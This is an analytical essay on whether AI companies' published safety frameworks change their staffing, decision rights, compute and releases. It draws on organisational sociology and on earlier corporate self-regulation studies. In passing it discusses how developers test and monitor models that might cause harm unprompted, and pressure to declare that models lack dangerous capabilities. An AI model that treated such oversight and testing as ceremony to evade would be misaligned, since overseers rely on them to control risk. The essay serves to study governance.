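# Do AI companies' safety frameworks change how the companies are organised?

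## What safety frameworks ask of AI companies

A safety framework is a public document that sets out how an AI developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. The risks covered are help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Companies deal with lesser harms under other policies.

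OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. All five are businesses, or parts of businesses, that compete to build and sell the most capable models. Under its framework, each company is expected to accept that a test result may delay a product, but the company runs the test and judges the result itself.

### From test to decision

Every step depends on the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Heron, which writes and repairs software much better than its predecessor, and wants to start selling it in six weeks. OpenAI's 2025 text describes the sequence of steps in enough detail to apply it to Heron.

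The developer first checks whether the rules cover the model, as they do Heron. OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model meant for outside release. They also cover agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that stay inside the company, if those agents substantially extend what AI can do.

Testers then try to draw out the most dangerous work Heron can do. They use a variant that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers start with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Where the automated results need checking, they follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

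The company then compares the test results with the framework's threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. Suppose Heron breaks into seven of ten practice networks, above the score fixed in advance. Staff send the results to a review body, a committee or officer charged with judging whether a model meets the framework. The review body weighs the evidence as a whole, including whether the practice networks were realistic and whether a human defender would have noticed the intrusion. Even with that score, it can find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more tests.

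This step involves a good deal of judgement. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks with international standards for risk management in *Safety frameworks and standards*, and found that developers often do not state why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. In Heron's case, no published formula converts a result of seven networks out of ten into a probability of a damaging attack.

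If the review body finds that Heron has reached the High level, the developer must have safeguards in place before release. OpenAI distinguishes two ways Heron could cause harm. A malicious customer might use it to attack someone, so the developer trains it to refuse, monitors how people use it, or sells it only to vetted customers. Heron might also do harm without anyone asking it to, so the developer needs evidence that it follows instructions, oversight of its actions and limits on what it can reach. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without safeguards. Staff then write a second report, which matches each route to harm with a safeguard, records how well the safeguard performed and estimates the remaining risk.

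The last step is to decide whether and how to release the model. At OpenAI, the review body makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination together. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ends with a "risk acceptance determination", in which the company judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For Heron, the decision may be to sell it in six weeks, sell it later, offer it only to a few vetted customers, or keep it inside the company.

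Models with higher risk ratings face stricter rules. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The 2025 text called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met this threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI was already revising the rules by then, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so the revision was not necessarily an attempt to evade the rules. A model rated Critical can still be released in some cases. CNA's *OpenAI launches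 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* described a November release to a small group of vetted customers.

Some commitments also depend on what rivals do. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google considers the safeguards on similar public models when it judges how much risk its own release would add. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the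 pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's policy came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed with a beta version in December 2023. Google DeepMind presented its framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Four days later, in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also made a promise about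 organisation, which was to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. By then, a California law, Senate Bill 53, also required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

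### The businesses that adopted them

When companies adopted these rules, they already had ways of deciding what to build and when to sell it. Their commercial arrangements for earning and raising money (ownership, investor rights, product schedules, pay and resource allocation) mostly reward speed.

AI developers depend on new models for revenue, because many of their subscribers and business customers can switch when a competitor offers something better. Releases also come close together. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account by Gallagher from the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system on the 12th and Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Anthropic published its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month. Rivals are at most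 a few months apart, so a test programme that delays a leading model by eight weeks can allow a competitor to release a better one first.

Inside an AI developer, researchers training the next model, product teams serving customers and safety staff running tests compete for scarce computing power. Safeguards continue to use computing power after the tests end, which leaves less for serving customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

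OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money from outside investors, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups draw on the budgets of large listed companies. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded out of concern for safety will come to behave like a profit maximiser. This is a prediction based on incentives, and an investor with a large stake also loses if a model causes a disaster, or if customers and governments stop trusting the company. But a delay is certain to cost money this quarter, while a disaster may never happen.

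AI developers commonly pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), so a missed launch that lowers the company's value also lowers the wealth of the engineer who trained the model and, quite possibly, of the colleague who tested it.

Anthropic writes that safety work depends on several teams, which sometimes have to give something up for it, and that it can run "at cross-purposes" with the company's short-term competitive and commercial needs. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" during testing, because a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced a very costly slowdown. He also said that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is evidence of the pressure,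 and he has little reason to invent it, but it does not show how far the pressure altered any decision.

At Heron, for example, the sales team might have promised customers a release date, the chips needed for a second round of tests might be booked for the next training run, and a competitor might be about to launch. Under these pressures, the company could cut back the second round even if nobody there is reckless.

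### What could change

The question is whether the frameworks have altered how these companies work, compared with what they would have done without them. A framework could change five things:

- The organisation chart, through new committees, officers, teams and reporting lines. OpenAI, in its beta framework, gave the technical work to a Preparedness team that would report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group.
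- Decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. Here the evidence is who can refuse, who can overrule the refusal, and whether either has happened.
- Staffing: how many people work on safety as a share of the company, what they know how to do, whom they answer to and how long they stay.
- Resources, chiefly money and research compute (the computing power used to develop models, as distinct from serving them to customers). A promise of "sufficient" resources means little without a figure, and the figure matters most when a product team wants the same chips.
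- What the company releases, and when. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claims a change of this kind: models need a safety review to move from research to internal use and on to customers, new requirements slow the pace of releases, and the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the company's own account.

A new committee is evidence of only the first change. It is easy to set up and outsiders can see it at once, while the other four changes are much harder to make and happen mostly out of sight. Two developers, each with a Heron, could have safety committees with identical charters and truthfully publish the same page on governance, yet handle a launch very differently. At one, the committee has its own testers and sees their results a month before the planned launch, and the sales team announces no date until the committee has reported. At the other, the committee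 receives the product team's test results on a Thursday for a Monday launch, and advises an executive who has already promised customers the date.

Evidence on the other four can mislead as well. If a committee has never blocked a release, it may be powerless, or product teams may fix problems beforehand because they expect a refusal. Safety teams can grow just because the whole company is growing. A model may come out late because of a software fault or a shortage of chips, and the company then has an incentive to attribute the delay to caution.

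The best evidence therefore comes from cases where a company's framework conflicts with its commercial interest and outsiders can find out which prevailed. If frameworks govern the companies, some of these conflicts should end with a company missing a release date, losing a sale or taking chips from a product team. If the business runs as it did before the framework, companies should usually escape the conflict by interpreting the test result generously, relaxing the rule or approving the model on schedule. Relaxing a rule is the hardest of these to interpret, because the developers said from the start that they would revise their frameworks as they learned more. The timing of a revision, and whether it removed an obligation that was about to become expensive, are better evidence than the fact that a company made one.

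## Why organisations adopt similar structures

Sociologists were studying how the official structure of a school, hospital or firm relates to the work inside it long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. They use the term "isomorphism" for the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble one another. "Decoupling" is a gap between formal policy and daily practice, or between a practice that staff carry out and the goal it should serve. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a company can set up a safety committee because a rival has one, and still follow the committee's decisions.

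### Structure as a source of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the blueprint of offices, departments, positions and programmes, and of the goals and policies that connect them. Earlier theorists, following Max Weber, had assumed that organisations build such structures because they are the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that staff broke rules and did not carry out some decisions, and that inspection was too vague to coordinate much.

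Meyer and Rowan therefore argued that legitimacy gives organisations a reason to build a structure even if it does not control the work. An organisation has legitimacy when others accept it as proper and competent. Ideas about what a responsible organisation should have come from laws, courts, professions and public opinion. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking their effect on the work, though they may still be correct.

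Safety departments are among their examples. Once people expected firms to have safety rules, departments and programmes, a firm without them was open to charges of negligence. A No Smoking sign gave some protection against such charges, even if nobody enforced it. Economic analyses can similarly reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and after a failure managers can cite them as proof that they acted prudently. An AI developer could use its test reports and committee minutes the same way after an accident.

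Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations with the expected structures also find it easier to obtain loans, donations and investment, and so are more likely to survive, regardless of how efficient they are.

But the expected structures cost money, and they often suit the work badly because general rules don't fit every job. An organisation would lose efficiency by enforcing them all and legitimacy by abandoning them. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore keep the structures but do the work in other ways, which they call decoupling.

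Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations decouple their formal structure from their actual work. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look at it closely. They state goals vaguely or in terms of activity rather than results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats and ignores cure rates. Staff settle conflicts between the rules and the job informally. Inspection becomes a ritual and remains one partly because boards, accrediting agencies and governments often accept credentials at face value. None of this requires dishonesty, and staff who keep up the formal appearance also commit themselves to making the organisation work in practice. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than others.

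Some organisations are more prone to decoupling than others. When buyers can judge an organisation's output, they gain rights to inspect it, and efficiency often determines success. Organisations rely more on following accepted rules when their methods are uncertain and their output is hard to judge. For example, customers and governments can inspect every car a manufacturer sells, but it is much harder to show that a high-school graduate was poorly educated.

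AI developers resemble the car maker in their product development and the school in their safety work. A customer can find out within days whether Heron, the imaginary coding model described earlier, repairs software well, but cannot tell whether it would help a criminal attack a power company or whether its safeguards would stop the criminal. If Meyer and Rowan are right, ceremony is more likely in a developer's safety work than in its product development.

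### Three pressures towards resemblance

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They define a field as a recognised area of activity, such as an industry together with its suppliers, customers and regulators. They argued that as managers each try to deal rationally with uncertainty and constraint, their organisations end up with much the same structure, culture and output. In their view, the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force behind the spread of bureaucracy. They identified three pressures that make organisations more alike.

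Coercive pressure comes from law and from dependence on other organisations. A government can require a particular structure, and a funder or large customer can make it a condition of funding or a contract. The organisation complies whether or not it thinks the structure is useful. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to be strong where an organisation depends heavily on another, or where a few suppliers control the resources a whole field needs. California's Senate Bill 53 is a simple example of coercive pressure through law.

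Mimetic pressure is the pressure to imitate other organisations when it is unclear what to do. It should be strong where goals are ambiguous or nobody knows which methods produce which results. Managers in that position often copy an organisation that appears successful, which is inexpensive and easy to defend if things go wrong. A developer that cannot tell how much testing makes a model safe enough might adopt whatever its most respected rival does.

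Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards. People who trained at the same universities, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers tend to have similar ideas about how to do their jobs. DiMaggio and Powell expected this pressure to grow as organisations hired by academic credentials and as their managers took part in professional associations. Safety researchers who change employers could spread one design for a review body across the industry, even if no law required it and no company decided to copy another.

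One organisation can face all of these pressures at once. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts what DiMaggio and Powell saw at WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET relied on, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who used the same few organisational models with many clients. WNET had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants advised it to adopt a more top-down structure. It came to look like any other broadcaster. The advice may have been good, but the station had reasons to follow it even if it was not.

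Organisations in the same niche will become similar without any of these pressures if competition is fierce and they survive or fail on their performance. Powell (2023) made this point in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture that looked back on the article. The three pressures are meant to explain resemblance where competition does not, and only in a well-structured field, whose members recognise one another as belonging to it.

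The theory may still apply to AI developers despite their fierce competition, because they compete mainly on their models' capability, price and release date. Few customers can compare two developers' review bodies, so the market probably does little to select the better design. This could change if large business customers began to demand proof of good safety governance before buying.

In the same lecture, Powell listed objections he would raise if he reviewed the article today. Coercive pressure sounds much like resource dependence, another theory in which organisations yield to whoever controls the resources they need. The article also barely covers conflicting pressures, as when two groups of professionals disagree. Such disagreements could easily arise inside an AI company, where security engineers and machine-learning researchers may have learned quite different ways to judge a risk.

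### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan were mainly concerned with organisations that adopt a policy and do not follow it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered the concept because pressure from auditors, regulators and campaigners was making it harder for organisations to adopt a policy and ignore it. Bromley and Powell therefore distinguished the gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy faithfully but it contributes little to its purpose.

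Heron can illustrate both. Suppose the framework requires two rounds of cybersecurity tests, and the company skips the second to meet its launch date. That is a gap between policy and practice, and anyone with access to the test records could find it. Now suppose the testers complete both rounds and the review body reads every page, but the practice networks are so unlike real ones that the testers learn almost nothing about the danger from the results. An inspector who only compared the records with the framework would find no fault.

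Bromley and Powell expected policy and practice to diverge mostly where enforcement is weak and an organisation adopts the policy for legitimacy. Means and ends are more likely to diverge where a policy's effects are hard to measure. This is clearly the case for severe AI risks, because disasters on the scale that the frameworks describe are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is little evidence that the tests work.

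A company with this problem may still have changed a great deal by hiring testers, giving them computing power and delaying Heron by a month. Large safety budgets therefore suggest that a framework has changed the company, but they are weak evidence that it reduces risk to the public.

Inferring a motive from either kind of gap is also unwise. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, found that multinational companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were intentional, while others emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated across the firm. At Heron's developer, a missed test could result from an executive's order or from two teams each thinking the other was running it.

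### How companies respond to the rules and shape them

So far organisations appear rather passive: pressure arrives, and they adopt a structure. Christine Oliver (1991), in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes*, objected to this picture and described five responses, which run from compliance to active resistance. Applied to a demand that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, they are:

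- Acquiescence. The developer runs the tests, because it has always done so, because others do, or because it has decided that compliance is worthwhile.
- Compromise. It runs some of them, or bargains for a later deadline or a narrower list of risks.
- Avoidance. It conceals the fact that it has not run them, keeps inspectors away from the work, or moves the activity to a place where the demand does not apply. Decoupling policy from practice belongs here.
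- Defiance. It ignores the demand, argues against it in public or attacks the people who make it.
- Manipulation. It brings its critics onto an advisory board, lobbies for a different standard or tries to control the body that sets the standard.

Oliver also predicted that organisations are more likely to comply when they expect to gain legitimacy or money by it, when they depend on whoever makes the demand, and when the law backs it. They are more likely to resist when different groups make incompatible demands, or when a rule conflicts with their own goals and limits their freedom to decide. A developer whose investors want speed and whose regulators want caution faces incompatible demands, so simple compliance would be surprising unless the law were strict.

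Meyer and Rowan had already listed alternatives to decoupling, and they thought each had a drawback. An organisation can refuse the expected structure, conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, openly admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform. An organisation that promises reform treats its future structure as the valid one, which weakens the standing of its present structure. AI developers take this risk when they publish frameworks that describe safeguards they have not yet built.

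Companies can also shape a rule by complying with it, without the deliberate campaign that Oliver's last category, manipulation, suggests. Lauren Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, examined how American employers responded to laws against discrimination at work. The laws gave little detail about what an employer had to do, and the government enforced them weakly. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman calls these symbolic structures because they show attention to the law, whether or not they also reduce discrimination.

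In later work, Edelman and her colleagues studied how this process affected the courts. Personnel managers and lawyers spread a shared idea of what good compliance looked like, and enough employers adopted it that it came to seem reasonable. Judges needed some way to tell responsible employers from careless ones, so they began to treat the presence of these structures as evidence of compliance. The regulated firms had therefore helped to decide what the law required of them, though few of them may have intended to.

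Meyer and Rowan noticed that car makers try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car and the court rules on when a manufacturer is liable. Rivals must then compete under rules that the established firms helped to define.

California's AI safety law leaves room for something similar, because developers write the frameworks that it requires them to follow. A developer could comply fully and still decide much of what compliance involves. A good argument for this arrangement is that developers know more about their models than legislators do, and a detailed statute would soon be out of date. But the arrangement also makes compliance a poor measure of how much a company has had to change.

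### When a formal policy begins to govern the work

Decoupling does not always last. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability was an accepted ideal in American education, but it had little to do with classroom practice at this school, where teachers had been largely free to work as they thought best. A new principal then set out to enforce accountability in their classrooms. Hallett calls this process recoupling, in which a formal policy and a practice that were loosely connected become tightly linked.

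The teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost much of their independence and had to give up familiar routines. People who have lived comfortably with a policy on paper may well object when someone starts to enforce it, so complaints from product teams about a review body can be a sign that it has begun to have an effect. A lack of complaints is harder to interpret, because the teams may have accepted the rules or the rules may never have required them to change anything.

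Meyer and Rowan's article is about decoupling, but two of its observations help to explain how recoupling might start. The first is that units inside an organisation gain power when they do well by standards that outsiders respect. An AI company could set up a safety team largely for appearances and later find that the team's reputation made it hard to overrule. The second is that an organisation strengthens its internal dissidents when it lacks the expected structures. By extension, an employee who objects to a launch is in a stronger position if the company has published a rule that the launch would break.

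Hallett studied a single school, which differed from an AI company in important ways. The principal had authority over the teachers, and the school did not risk losing its market to a competitor within months if it became stricter. His study shows that recoupling can happen, and that it may depend on a person with the authority and the will to enforce a policy. It does not show how often recoupling happens in a fast-moving industry. Since it can happen, the date of an observation matters, because a framework that had no effect in its first year could still govern releases by its third.

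### Why resemblance proves little

If five AI developers had nearly identical safety committees, an observer might conclude that the committees were for show. Johnson's newsletter essay *The Responsible AI Cage* makes a similar argument about ethics frameworks and advisory boards, but it offers only anecdotes to support the claim that they have little effect on decisions.

AI companies may have similar safety structures because they face many of the same dangers, not because they copied one another. Surgeons everywhere scrub their hands before operating because infection is dangerous in every hospital. AI developers build similar models by similar methods, so careful engineers at different companies might independently decide to test a model for its ability to attack computer networks, and to have someone other than its builders judge the result. Even if the companies did copy one another,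 that would not by itself make their committees ineffective. A developer can copy a rival's capability threshold to save time and then apply it strictly.

The pattern of adoption gives some clue to why companies adopted a structure. If they wanted to control a risk, their arrangements should vary with that risk. A developer with weak models would need fewer controls, and one that lets AI agents work inside its own network would add controls there. If they wanted legitimacy, developers with very different models should publish similar documents at about the same time, probably soon after a law, a summit or a scandal. But the reason for adopting a structure does not determine its later effects. In the school Hallett studied, the structures were only loosely connected to the teaching until someone enforced them.

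Isomorphism gives reason to expect that companies will come to look alike, but only decoupling gives reason to expect that their commercial practice will stay the same as they do. Powell's lecture also separates these ideas, listing homogeneity, symbolic conformity and non-conformity as different effects of institutions. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but quite varied practices. Even a thorough comparison of published frameworks therefore cannot test for decoupling at AI companies.

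A framework might change how a company works, yet executives might weaken it under commercial pressure. The contrast between real change and ceremony leaves out this possibility. Suppose Heron's developer follows its framework exactly. The review body finds that Heron has crossed a threshold, the launch slips by two months, and the company loses customers. Before the next model is ready, executives raise the threshold. Staff follow the new rule just as carefully, and the next model launches on time.

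Comparing the company's conduct with its current policy would show full compliance on both occasions. To see the change, a reader would have to compare the old framework with the new one and know what the company gave up to follow the old one. Even with that evidence, the executives may have changed the threshold because they learned that the original was too cautious. If learning drives the revisions, some of them should make the rules stricter, and the company should be able to point to test results or incidents that prompted each change.

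The table sets out what to expect in each of these cases for the five things a framework could change. A company may fit one column in its staffing and another in its releases.

| What could change | If the framework changes the company | If commercial arrangements continue as before | If the framework changes the company but commercial pressure rewrites the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation chart | Review bodies keep their reporting lines and their work when leaders change or a launch is late. | New committees appear after a law, a scandal or a rival's announcement, but meet rarely or only after the real decision. | Review bodies do the work their charters describe, until executives narrow their remit because it has become costly. |
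| Decision rights | Someone without responsibility for sales can refuse a release, and some refusals stand. | Reviewers advise. Executives with commercial targets decide, and they overrule or bypass objections. | Refusals stand under the existing rules. Executives then raise the threshold or remove the requirement to halt. |
| Staffing | Safety staff grow as a share of the company, have the skills to challenge product teams, and stay. | Safety staff grow only as fast as the company, answer to product managers, or leave after losing disputes. | Skilled staff stay and apply the rules, but spend less time on whether to release a model and more on documenting releases. |
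| Money and research compute | Safety teams have a definite allocation and keep it when chips are scarce. | Safety teams receive what is left after model training and customer service. | Safety teams receive what the framework requires, but each revision requires fewer or cheaper tests. |
| Releases | Some models come out late, in restricted form or not at all, at a cost to the company and for reasons found in the framework. | Release dates follow product schedules and rivals' launches, and reviews nearly always end in time. | The framework delays some models. Similar delays become rarer after a revision removes the rule that caused them. |

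## What earlier corporate reforms did to staffing and practice

Companies adopted formal reforms under outside pressure decades before AI developers published safety frameworks. American chemical manufacturers promised to manage pollution better, employers promised fairer promotion, and boards promised to return spare cash to shareholders. Researchers later compared such promises with records of what the organisations did. They detected no effect from some reforms, while others changed who became a manager or how an agency spent its money.

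### Responsible Care and the problem of comparison

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40% to 58%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

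The codes required companies to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but each company chose its own targets. As King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by designing a cleaner production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress in a yearly report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to verify. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes but had not expelled any.

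Many economists expected little from a programme without penalties. The whole industry often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate, as Lenox noted in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), so a single company can save money by leaving the effort to others. A heavy polluter might also join to benefit from the other members' reputation. Other scholars, drawing on DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, thought the programme could work anyway because members might shame laggards at meetings, absorb new values or copy one another's better methods.

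Nash and Howard studied Responsible Care members at 16 facilities in 1995, in work that King and Lenox cite, and found that it most influenced firms that already had some environmental programme. But studying members alone cannot show how much they would have improved anyway. If a plant cuts its emissions by 30% after joining, and similar plants outside Responsible Care do the same, then joining probably added nothing, even if the plant's manager credits it. This may well have happened, because the whole industry was becoming cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed that trend mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

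King and Lenox therefore compared members with non-members before and after the programme began, using data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of the emissions that factories report. The sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one requiring emergency action after a one-pound spill counted 5,000 times as much as one requiring it only after a 5,000-pound spill. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by the gap between its actual and predicted emissions.

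At the outset, members of Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members, and they polluted more than firms of similar size in the same business. Comparing the two groups on a single date would have made the programme look harmful. King and Lenox instead measured how much each firm improved from one year to the next, and some of their models also allowed for lasting differences between firms. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster.

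Toxic emissions are only one subject the codes covered, and accidents are too rare to be a good measure of a firm's performance. The codes also called for members to train their suppliers and customers, so the comparison would understate the programme's effect if non-members improved as a result. Firms chose whether to join, so members may also have differed from non-members in ways that the data did not capture. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than the members' annual reports, which recorded progress in adopting the codes but did not compare members with any outside group.

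Researchers would struggle to repeat this comparison for AI safety frameworks. The leading American developers all have one, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with, and no public register shows how each company tested its models before 2023. A developer's own account of how its framework changed its work is the same kind of evidence as a chemical company's progress report. Records from one company before and after it adopted a rule are more useful, particularly if a competitor in the same market had no such rule.

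### Buybacks that companies announced but did not carry out

When a company announces a share buyback, its board has approved a plan to buy some of its own shares from investors. Investors usually welcome this because it suggests that managers have confidence in the business and will not spend spare cash on needless acquisitions. The plan specifies a number of shares but sets no date, and the company does not have to buy any.

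In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) examined share buyback plans at large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their data covered 2,652 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year), and they tracked purchases for five years after each plan. On average, firms had left unbought 57% of the shares they promised to buy under earlier plans.

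The researchers wanted to know which firms kept their promise to buy back stock, and suspected that chief executives would rather keep the cash under their own control. They built an index of the chief executive's power over the board, based on how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the executive took over, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock.

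Firms also bought back less stock if they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own buyback plans, or if they had previously announced incentive plans for executives and then granted few of the shares set aside for them. Both patterns were stronger where the chief executive dominated the board. Westphal and Zajac concluded that executives learn from their own or their colleagues' experience that they can announce a policy without carrying it out.

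The effect of power was statistically detectable but small. In an average year firms bought about 9% of the promised shares, and a firm one standard deviation above the mean in chief-executive power bought about 0.4 percentage points less. Firms may also have broken their promises because they were short of money. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported on a study of more than 7,600 buyback programmes announced between 1980 and 2000, which found that firms showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt and other financial measures, so distress is unlikely to explain all of their result.

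The study measured purchases only at firms that had announced a buyback. It can therefore show which firms followed through, but not whether announcing a plan led them to buy more shares than they otherwise would have. Whether adopters follow through is a different question from the one King and Lenox asked, and it may be easier to answer for AI companies because it requires only variation among developers that already have frameworks.

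Firms in which large institutional investors held more stock tended, if anything, to complete less of their buyback plans. A disclosure rule may have done more to improve completion. From January 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to report each quarter how many shares they had bought back. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies were more likely to complete them than earlier programmes. Because the rule applied to listed companies generally, there was no similar group without it for comparison, and better business conditions could explain part of the change. An AI developer that promises a series of tests but publishes no record of running them is in much the same position as a company with a buyback plan before 2004.

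### Making someone responsible

The most useful evidence on staffing comes from American employers' efforts to promote more women and Black employees. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers had to report regularly to the federal government on the sex and race of their staff in each type of job. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of when each workplace had introduced particular diversity measures. They could then compare the sex and race of a workplace's managers before and after it adopted a measure, and with those of managers at workplaces that had not adopted it.

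Training managers about bias and rating them on diversity were the least effective ways to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came where the employer made somebody responsible for the result, by appointing a diversity manager, setting up a committee or task force, or adopting a plan with goals that staff had to review. The other measures also worked better at these workplaces.

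A likely reason is that training gives every manager a little to do but makes nobody responsible for checking whether the number of women in senior jobs has changed. Someone whose own job depends on that number will check it, ask why it has not changed and press others to act.

Employers chose which measures to adopt, and a company that appoints a diversity manager may already care more about the goal than one that buys a training course. This could explain some of the difference. The researchers also relied on employers to remember when they had introduced each measure. But they had long records, so they could compare each workplace with its own past, which removes many of the lasting differences between employers. The evidence for naming a responsible person is therefore stronger than the evidence for any other condition considered here, though it comes from only one kind of reform.

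The reform's results were also easy to count, since a diversity manager can find out each year how many managers are women. Averted disasters can't be counted, so appointing a safety officer at an AI company should do more to make the company follow its safety policies than to ensure that following them reduces risk.

### Inspectors and penalties

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined under what conditions facilities that had committed to self-policing went on to comply better with the law. Their data covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations could receive lighter penalties.

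Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to self-police when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-policing was least effective at the facilities where the public most needed improvement.

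Facilities under threat may have been less likely to keep their promises because a company facing a threat promises whatever will end it, while one that volunteers already intends to change. An explicit threat may also weaken people's sense that they are obeying the law because it is right. Penalties may still matter, because the regulators whose close inspection helped facilities keep their promises could also punish them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace conventional enforcement. Their data make it hard to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the fines that can follow. Regulators also choose which facilities to watch, and those facilities may differ from the rest.

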